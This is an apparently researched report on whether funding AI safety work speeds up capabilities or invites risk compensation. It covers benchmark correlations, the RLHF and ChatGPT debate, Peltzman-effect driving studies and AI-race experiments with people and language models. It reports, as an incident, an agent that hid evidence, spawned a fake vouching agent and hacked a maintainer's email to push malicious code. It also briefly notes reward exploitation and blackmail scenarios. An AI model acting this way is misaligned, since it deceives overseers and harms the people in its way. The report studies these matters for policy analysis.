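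They argue that benchmarks influence funding, and that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or worsen as models grow. If a safety property improves with scale, they expect developers to improve it anyway by building better models. For a funder, this raises a concern about additionality as much as spillovers, because the grant may speed up an improvement that was already coming.

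But a high correlation may only show that more capable models do better on the safety test, not that research on the safety problem makes models more capable. For example, more capable models score higher on ETHICS, but a project to teach models moral norms wouldn't necessarily improve their maths. A low correlation doesn't rule out spillovers either, since a technique for resisting jailbreaks could also make a model better at other tasks. If the proposed fund that caps projects' correlation with capability used figures like these, it could reject harmless projects and accept ones with large spillovers.

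Ren and colleagues' data show that popular tests fail to separate the problems alignment theory describes from general ability, which may be a fault of the tests. The data do not establish their further claim that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research.

### Later comparisons across models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 safety and capability tests. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability rankings was negative. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024, and they broadly support *Safetywashing*.

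Some of the overlap comes from the questions. In a BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. So models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

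Desai and colleagues also found that the way a test was scored was a better predictor than its subject of which other tests it resembled. This is a problem for the whole approach, since scores on a multiple-choice safety test may correlate with scores on multiple-choice capability tests partly because the tests share a format.

Refusals involved a different kind of tradeoff, in which models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Safety training can thus make a product less useful even if its maths and science scores do not change.

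For AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, the relation between capability and safety is less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score for about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. The score correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation would mean that more capable models behaved worse in those scenarios, but it shrank to −0.16 when the study grew to 40 models.

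Small samples were especially unreliable. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour seemed to trade off strongly against refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but across 18 models the correlation was only 0.02. An agent can also score as safe because it is incompetent, since AgentHarm, one of the tests, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety, but the study does not establish causes.

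*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular rating of general quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of the safety tests with low capability correlations were barely related to each other, except for the three jailbreak tests. The aspects of safety that are largely independent of capability therefore seem to be separate properties, and a spillover measured for one is weak evidence about the others.

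### From test scores to the effect of a grant

Differences in scores between models are hard to attribute to any one cause. A rich developer can afford both a larger model and more safety work, so its models may score well on both capabilities and safety even if neither kind of work helps the other. Experiments that test the same model before and after applying a safety method avoid this problem. They can show how the method changes that model's scores, but a grant's effect also depends on whether the research would have happened anyway, whether developers use the results, and what they would have used instead.

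Improving a chatbot is also different from speeding up frontier research. Raters much preferred InstructGPT, which could bring in revenue and investment, but their ratings don't show how much sooner OpenAI could train a more powerful successor. Estimating that would require knowing how much time or compute a safety method saves the people developing new models. None of these studies measures those savings, so they can't provide the spillover figures that the race models and Gan's compute model require.

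The table groups the results by research area. The middle column shows how performance changed when researchers applied a method, which is the closest these studies come to measuring a spillover. The last column gives correlations across models, which are weaker evidence. A blank cell means the studies above include no measurement.

| Research area | Change in performance after applying the method | Correlation of safety tests with capability |
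|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but reading and translation scores fell; in Anthropic's tests, small models lost and large ones gained | 62% to 79% |
| Reward modelling | Raters preferred a model trained on newer comparisons | |
| Refusal training for reasoning models | Average loss of 7 to 39 points with ordinary training; little or no loss with some newer methods | |
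| Resistance to jailbreaks | | −43% to −28% |
| Avoiding misconceptions | | 81% |
| Oversight of advanced AI | | 78% to 89% |
| Machine ethics | | 82% for moral knowledge; −67% to −50% for conduct |
| Social bias | | −37% to 77%, depending on the test |
| Calibration | | 20% or 96%, depending on the measure |
| Limiting dangerous knowledge | | −88% to −81% |
| Preventing blackmail and leaks by agents | | −44% with 21 models; −16% with 40 |
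| Interpretability | | |
| Detecting anomalies and hidden backdoors | | |

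## The case of RLHF

Experiments can show how RLHF changes a model, but not what the AI industry would have done without the safety researchers who developed it. When they began, OpenAI was a nonprofit that relied on donations, so their work resembles research that a safety subsidy might pay for. RLHF later helped to produce ChatGPT, and critics think the research brought dangerous AI closer. Paul Christiano, who led much of it, thinks it did more good than harm.

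### From a 2017 experiment to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. That year he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on learning from human preferences. Their AI systems played video games and controlled simulated robots, and people compared pairs of short clips and chose the better behaviour.

A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 gave weak results. In 2018 Christiano's colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team published a follow-up that seemed ready to use in products. Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI then used RLHF to train InstructGPT, which it offered to customers in early 2022.

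OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, the fastest growth of any consumer app up to then. That month Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly of $10 billion, although they had reportedly been in talks since October. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft added one to its search engine Bing a day later. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, released Claude.

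Human feedback is now only one part of training. Labs also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers and code that has to pass tests. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek described in detail how it trained its R1 model, which learned to reason mainly from automatic checks. A later stage used reward models of human preferences to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Experience with RLHF may have made it easier for labs to apply reinforcement learning to checkable tasks. If so, that is a further capability spillover, which participants in the 2023 debate about RLHF did not count.

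### Whether harder research needed RLHF first

Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay, and readers argued with him in the comments. He mainly argued that researchers needed a working version of RLHF before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if it worked.

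Some proposals for the harder problems also build on RLHF. In "debate", two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges which is right. In "recursive reward modelling", AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Both methods, like RLHF, train a system on judgments that are expensive to collect. Researchers can also use RLHF to create small examples of the failures they fear, such as a model that learns to mislead a weak rater.

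The objection Christiano found most compelling concerns timing. Most of the follow-up methods worked poorly on models like GPT-3 and began to work only on later ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than those they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to build RLHF and worked on methods that suited smaller models in the meantime.

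Other critics think RLHF displaced a safer kind of AI. In their view, a model that only predicts text is less likely to pursue goals of its own than one that learns to earn high ratings. Christiano suspected the difference in safety was small. He also thought it was never realistic to hope that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models.

Some also worried that RLHF covers up faults that developers would otherwise have to fix properly. Christiano replied that developers would have covered up most of the same faults with cruder methods. His reply is plausible for offensive or unhelpful answers, which companies had strong commercial reasons to suppress. If he is right, RLHF removed few obstacles that would have forced developers to find a deeper solution.

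### Whether chatbots needed RLHF

Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' revenue in early 2023, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. In imitation learning, a model copies examples of good answers, without a reward model or trial and error. One commenter found Christiano's claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

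Christiano pointed to several other differences. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, and the underlying model had improved since GPT-3. The public had also not noticed how good language models had become. Another participant added that a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions was already available to software developers and had not become as popular.

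Commenters compared two earlier OpenAI models to separate these effects. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and Christiano judged the improvement real but modest. But OpenAI may have made other changes to the second model too. The first model also learned partly from outputs that human raters had scored highly, so the comparison tests what reinforcement learning added to human ratings. It is little help in estimating how good a chatbot companies could have built if nobody had worked on learning from human ratings.

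A second comparison was Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened users in February 2023. The commenter who had questioned Christiano accepted another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that was right, the commenter argued, the best alternative to RLHF had produced a commercially unviable product. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways other models without RLHF did not.

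The case of Sydney suggests that RLHF's commercial value may come less from better typical answers than from fewer disastrous ones. The safety and commercial benefits would then be hard to separate, because a company can release a chatbot widely only if it rarely embarrasses them. A comparison of average answers, like the one between the two earlier models, could miss most of this effect.

### The $10 billion estimate

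The same commenter estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of that to RLHF. This figure is separate from Microsoft's reported $10 billion. The commenter expected most of the extra money to come from Google's internal budgets and investors in the wider industry.

The supporting calculation started from a guess that AI investment in 2023 would total $200 billion to $500 billion. The commenter thought this total could vary by about half, depending on market conditions and which products took off, and that products accounted for half of the variation. By this estimate, all products together accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that amount.

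Each of these inputs was a guess. Another reader thought the largest technology companies would invest only about $50 billion combined, and calculated that each would have to hire about 55,000 people to spend that much on its own. The commenter's method leaves only $12.5 billion of a $50 billion total for all products, so $10 billion for ChatGPT alone looks too high. But the $50 billion total leaves out start-ups.

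Christiano at first called the estimate unreasonable. He argued that people were underrating language models and would have realised this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, only 15 weeks after ChatGPT. He then accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by $10 billion, once it was clear that this meant an increase of 2% to 5%.

Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed eight to sixteen. The commenter thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI than most investment does, giving each dollar perhaps three to five times the usual effect. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, the commenter's minimum, it brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks on the commenter's figures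 and by half a week to two weeks on Christiano's.

### What a few weeks are worth

Christiano thought losing a few weeks would not matter much, because most effective safety work will happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous and researchers can study realistic failures. If all of AI development happens a month earlier, safety researchers lose a month with weak models but have just as much time with the dangerous ones. He also expected that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest.

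The first argument fails if the extra investment also shortens the final stage. *A note about differential technological development* gives another reason to value time early on. Some alignment research needs new concepts that build on one another, so adding many researchers later can't make up for lost years. Work that observes how current models behave is easier to divide among many people.

The commenter who gave the $10 billion estimate worried most about the number of competitors, because regulation would be harder with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Another reader thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and sudden advances can make the public more willing to support regulation.

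Time looks scarcer now than it did in 2023. Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. Four weeks would be about a thirteenth of that year, a much larger share than of a decade. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. In 2023 he thought it unwise to delay AI by avoiding methods that make it more useful. The two positions are compatible, because his new argument concerns stolen algorithms. But the new argument gives funders a reason to ask whether a safety method would also improve training in ways that rivals could copy or steal.

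### Safety researchers as a small part of the field

Christiano also argued that safety researchers' accidental contributions should be a small part of total AI progress. These researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and each additional person working on AI at the same time adds less than the one before. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team out of roughly 400 employees, or less than 2%. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

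A headcount is a reasonable guide to the average project, but one exceptional project can matter more than all the others combined. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn the general rule, and his critic argued that they did for RLHF. The critic said that when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF programme, and many of the same people worked there.

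Christiano answered that ChatGPT came from the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. He expected that Schulman would have built something equally good anyway. The critic was unconvinced, because Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. The critic wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, from September 2022, also used RLHF, but Irving had helped to develop it, so it does not settle the matter.

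Christiano thought the case against safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models in general was stronger than the case against RLHF. A safety subsidy could also advance capabilities if it pays for people and computing infrastructure that a lab also uses for capability research.

### Learning by building

Finally, Christiano argued that a community that avoids all useful work will not know how to put its ideas into practice. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who often dismisses safety plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought people with engineering experience would be less pessimistic, because they can build complicated systems in small steps and fix problems as they appear. He compared avoiding useful methods to keeping taxes painful to pay so that the public will oppose new ones.

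This is a good argument for hands-on research, but a weaker one for developing a commercially valuable method before companies do. Researchers can also gain experience by working with methods that companies already use.

One commenter compared some of the experiments Christiano favours to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that a weak AI system that outwits a weak overseer threatens nobody. He supported outside oversight for riskier experiments, because researchers tend to underestimate the dangers of their own work and those who worry least are the most likely to do such work. The same bias could affect his estimate of RLHF's harm.

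### If others would have built it anyway

A commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have built it anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it also advanced AI capabilities. Christiano answered that the main effect anyone has in science is to make things happen sooner, and that critics still have to weigh any harm against the benefits.

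Christiano can't claim the full safety benefit of RLHF and also excuse its commercial effects on the ground that someone else would have invented it. If someone else would have, his work added less benefit as well as less harm. The critic who gave the $10 billion estimate remembered people arguing both that the research would probably not happen without them and that it had little commercial value. Christiano said he had always expected someone to build RLHF eventually.

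But the benefit and the harm need not shrink by the same proportion, because research and products may gain different amounts of time. A simple version is

net benefit = b · T<sub>s</sub> − c · T<sub>p</sub>

where T<sub>s</sub> is the extra time that safety researchers had to study RLHF, T<sub>p</sub> is how much earlier it reached popular products, b is the benefit of each extra year of study and c is the harm from each year of earlier products.

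Suppose that OpenAI had a usable method in 2020 and that companies would otherwise have built one in 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. Safety researchers then gained three years and products gained half a year, so the work did more good than harm unless c is more than six times b. If researchers could make good use of only one of those years, because the follow-up methods did not work yet, the threshold drops to twice b.

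A subsidy is more likely to help if it pays for research long before companies want the results, as long as researchers can use the extra time. Once companies have adopted a method, improvements to it reach products almost immediately. A commenter who doubted that RLHF had caused the race between companies said a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would basically be capability research. Christiano also thought work on RLHF needed its own justification, such as a clear alignment failure it would help fix.

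### How much safety RLHF bought

These arguments assume that RLHF brought a substantial safety benefit, which is also disputed. *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a collection of short online posts, includes an exchange about whether InstructGPT was really better aligned than GPT-3. One participant thought it was, because insofar as it tried to do anything, it mostly tried to do what users wanted. The other thought it still mainly produced text like its training data, with a few habits added by human feedback. On that view, the gain in alignment was unclear and probably small, even though InstructGPT gave more helpful answers and made up less information.

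In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton regard RLHF as a stopgap because it rewards a model for getting a high score, not for wanting to help people. As systems become more capable, they learn to exploit the scoring.

Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute tested earlier in the year. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, but a human maintainer of the software stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of its actions, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano had already written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that labs train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent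 incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical.

The warning applies to more than human feedback, since agents also earn rewards on tasks that computers score. The GitHub incident therefore can't show how much of the problem comes from RLHF, but it shows that a model can still deceive people to complete a task after modern safety training. RLHF helps most clearly in ordinary conversation, where people can recognise a bad answer. It protects less well when an agent can hide what it has done, and that kind of behaviour is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

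Christiano had expected simple RLHF to fail eventually, so the warning fits his earlier view. It makes his defence depend more on the further research that RLHF was supposed to enable. According to Patel's summary of the interview, better scoring and fixes for reward exploitation should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

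Researchers still disagree about whether the follow-up methods can succeed. In an August 2026 debate recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky argued that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Early RLHF research may deserve part of the credit if these methods succeed, but otherwise its safety benefit consists mostly of better-behaved chatbots and whatever researchers learned from the failures.

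### What evidence would settle the dispute

The dates, user numbers, rival releases and OpenAI's training of its models are on record. How much RLHF affected investment, and when others would have built it, can only be estimated, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. The table lists evidence that could narrow the disagreement.

| Disputed question | What people already know | What would help to decide it |
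|---|---|---|
| Could imitation have produced an equally successful chatbot? | text-davinci-003 was modestly better than text-davinci-002; Sydney behaved badly, for disputed reasons | Trials in which users get the same base model with each kind of training, the same interface and the same price, including users who try to provoke it |
| Would others have built RLHF, and when? | Early RLHF teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had people in common | Research plans from before November 2022 at labs with no ties to those teams |
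| How much investment did ChatGPT cause? | Google and Microsoft announced chatbots within about ten weeks; Microsoft's talks with OpenAI reportedly began earlier | Companies' AI budgets from before and after the release, with the reasons they recorded for any changes |
| Did early RLHF research speed up work on harder problems? | Many follow-up methods did not work well until models were larger | Histories of later safety methods that trace which results depended on RLHF research before 2021 |
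| How much does RLHF reduce serious risk? | It improves ordinary answers, but agents that have been through safety training can still deceive people | Tests of agents from the same base model, with and without human feedback, on tasks where they can hide misconduct |

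## How people respond to safety improvements and to racing

Nobody can rerun history without RLHF to see whether it led developers to take more risks. Economists have much more data on drivers, who have received many safety improvements since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have paid people to compete in a simplified AI race.

### Seat belts and highway deaths

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, stronger windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment.

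In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safety rules by taking more risks. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found almost no difference. The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

Peltzman's result depends heavily on the estimate of what would have happened without the safety rules. The rate of car deaths in the US fell by about 3% a year on average from 1920 to 2010, so a fall after the rules took effect could be a continuation of the earlier trend. Peltzman later told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that if an undergraduate handed in the same research today, he would ask her to redo it.

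Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths and used poor proxies for some of the causes. After correcting the model for these problems and for the involvement of motorcycles, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians.

A more detailed analysis, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (*American Journal of Public Health*, 1981), used data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978 and linked the federal standards to about 37,000 fewer deaths. Cars that met the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, although more reckless driving would be expected to increase them. Seat belts might even make people more careful. *Peltzman Effect*, a post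 on the blog Angry Bear, cites a suggestion by the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav that putting on a belt reminds drivers of the danger.

These studies have weaknesses too. Careful people may be more likely to buy cars with the latest safety equipment, which would make the equipment look more effective than it is. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, add that police accident reports leave out every driver who avoided a crash. Experiments in controlled settings remove the danger that drivers would normally weigh against speed. So the evidence doesn't rule out some risk compensation among ordinary drivers, but it gives little support to Peltzman's claim that this compensation cancelled the whole safety gain.

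### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing gives researchers cleaner data because drivers in NASCAR, the main American series, have similar ability and race similar cars with compulsory safety equipment, mostly in dry weather. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used this setting in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* to study how drivers respond to safer cars.

Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that, in data from 1972 to 1993, a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. In a separate analysis, five drivers with long careers had more accidents as their cars became safer, so a changing mix of drivers is unlikely to explain the whole result.

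If a 10% improvement means 10% fewer injuries per accident, and 2% more reckless driving means 2% more accidents, total injuries fall by 8.2%. Drivers therefore cancel about a fifth of the safety gain. *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) quotes Sobel and Nesbit's finding that total injuries did fall.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single large safety change in NASCAR. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, identifies it as the introduction of the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. Pope and Tollison found that accidents on the track and danger to spectators and pit crews increased afterwards. The device did not protect these bystanders, so they bore some of the risk created by the drivers' extra confidence.

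It is hard to be sure that the device caused the increase. NASCAR required head-and-neck restraints from October 2001, but The Washington Times (2001) reported that 42 of the 43 drivers in the top series already wore one regularly. NASCAR also cushioned track walls and improved seats after the star driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash that February. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that over the next five years accidents became more common but injuries fell, and none of the 3,000 crashes in competition killed anyone.

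Estimates for Formula One suggest stronger risk compensation. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 appear to have left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that racers compensate more than ordinary drivers because they have more to gain. Driving slightly faster can greatly improve a racer's chance of winning but saves a commuter only a few minutes. In his model, commuters are already close to their ceiling. The racing studies fit this explanation but don't test it, because none varies how much drivers gain from speed.

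### A race between paid participants

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies in a technology race. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. They played in pairs, and in each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps.

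Each choice also earned money in experimental units, with 100 units worth £2:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was

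q = m · (number of Unsafe choices / number of rounds)

where m was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

A small lead was very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 units even with m at 90%, because the risk of a setback would be only 10%.

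Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when m was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

### Players who fall behind

The study's title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. They looked at how each choice related to the previous round and to the players' positions. After both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step that player was ahead, so players who had fallen behind were more likely to take risks.

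This pattern is fragile. It is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first choice, and not significant without it. The estimate also changes direction after rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything, possibly because Unsafe steps are longer, so people who often choose them tend to get ahead.

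The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the main analysis, players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This resembles the race models in which one developer's caution depends on what it expects from the others. But people's choices depend on the whole earlier race, so the result doesn't prove that one Unsafe move caused the next.

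### Whether lower danger led to more risk

Comparing the groups gives a rough test of risk compensation. If a winner chooses Unsafe 56% of the time, the risk of a setback is about 51% when m is 90% and about 33% when m is 60%. Players would have had to choose Unsafe about 85% of the time to cancel this improvement, but they didn't increase their risk-taking.

Participants did choose Unsafe more often when m was 10% than when it was 60%. At 10%, the extra Unsafe choices raised a winner's risk from 5.6% to 6.4%, which cancels only about 3% of the safety gain. They could not have cancelled all of it, because even a player who always chose Unsafe would face a risk of only 10%. This comparison is also less reliable, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later and recruited a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of that group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference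 in behaviour was not significant after they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

None of the groups received a subsidy for safety. Lowering m made Unsafe development less dangerous, but Safe development was still as slow and paid as little as before. A direct test would pay players to choose Safe. Unsafe pays 1.4 units more per round whatever the rival does, so a bonus of 1.4 units for each Safe choice, for example, would remove that difference. The bonus would total about 13 units over nine rounds, but a player could still win 100 units by getting slightly ahead. Researchers could also test capability spillovers by having the same payment make Safe steps longer.

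Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments test transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. A safety bonus would be easy to add to these experiments, and comparing it with the other policies would help show whether a subsidy works without limits on racing.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

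Some models responded to danger much more strongly than people did. The table shows how often players chose Unsafe, with the resulting risk of a setback for a typical winner in brackets. The human figures exclude the first round, and each model figure comes from only 20 players.

| Player | m = 10% | m = 60% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% (6%) | 56% (33%) | 56% (51%) |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% (1%) | 15% (9%) | 15% (13%) |
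| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% (6%) | 50% (30%) | 57% (51%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% (10%) | 72% (43%) | 54% (49%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% (10%) | 80% (48%) | 70% (63%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% (8%) | 71% (42%) | 63% (56%) |

When m fell from 90% to 60%, Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe more often, which cancelled about two thirds of the safety gain. If it had kept choosing Unsafe 54% of the time, its risk would have fallen to 32% instead of 43%.

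Claude Opus 5 went further, almost never choosing Unsafe when m was 90% and almost always choosing it when m was 10%. Its risk of a setback therefore rose from about zero to about 10% as the technology became safer, and its expected earnings rose slightly, from 59 to 61 units in a nine-round race. This is like the case in Trammell's model where a lab that was holding back starts to deploy, which benefits the lab by its own standards but raises total risk.

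People's play also varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. The human players used all 11, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

The models' choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave. Telling a model that it represented a bold executive rather than a cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Models may also misunderstand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time.

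### From drivers and players to AI companies

Racing drivers are probably a better comparison for AI companies than ordinary drivers, because both compete with rivals for a prize and a small lead can matter a lot. But NASCAR drivers could learn how well their equipment worked from about 600 crashes a year. AI companies have no such record of catastrophes, so they could easily misjudge how much extra risk a new safety method allows them to take.

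Drivers also risk their own lives, while an AI company bears only part of the harm from a disaster. The company may therefore have little caution left to relax, or it may be in the "dangerous valley", where a release is safe enough for the company but not for society. The human race experiment doesn't test the effect of this difference, because the players bore all the losses themselves. Its stakes were also tiny, with a top prize of £2.

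Boards, investors and regulators also make companies harder to compare with drivers. A driver decides alone in seconds, but a company can take months over a release and set rules in advance. Suppose a board allows any release with less than a 1% chance of disaster. If safety research halves the danger, the company can build a more capable system until the chance is back at 1%, which cancels the whole safety gain. If a regulator instead limits how capable the system can be, the company can't do this. Investors may push for a faster release under either rule.

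These studies therefore make some risk compensation by AI companies plausible, especially in a close race, but a funder can't use them to estimate how large it would be. Companies' own records would be more useful because they could show whether a new safeguard led managers to bring a release forward or approve a more powerful system, and how much risk those managers thought they were accepting before and after.

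## Public funding of safety research: reasons, programmes and limits

Governments have started to fund AI safety research without firm evidence on how companies will respond to the funding. They give three main reasons: companies do too little safety work, officials need knowledge that does not come from the companies, and people will trust and use AI more if it is safer. These reasons can conflict. If a safety method also makes AI products more useful, an official who wants people to adopt AI will consider it a success, while one who wants to fund work that companies neglect will consider it a poor use of public money.

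### Work that companies neglect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of harm that developers cause but do not pay for, the usual economic reason for a subsidy. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They based that figure on a judgment about priorities and, unlike Jones, did not calculate how much risk the money would remove.

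British officials have made a similar argument. Geoffrey Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under‑resourced challenges of our time" when Britain launched a grant programme for it in July 2025, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Irving, who started OpenAI's RLHF work on language models, is now chief scientist of the government's AI Security Institute, which runs the programme.

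Guest and colleagues add that companies can see usefulness more easily than danger. A developer quickly learns from users and standard tests whether its system has become more helpful, but it is much harder to measure whether a rare disaster has become less likely. Researchers also make slower progress on a problem when they can't measure that progress. Guest and colleagues conclude that public funders should concentrate on reducing large-scale risks and leave usefulness to companies, which already have strong reasons to pay for it.

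### Knowledge that does not come from companies

A government that depends on AI companies for information can't easily check what they tell it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. The Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method aligned the models with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the method.

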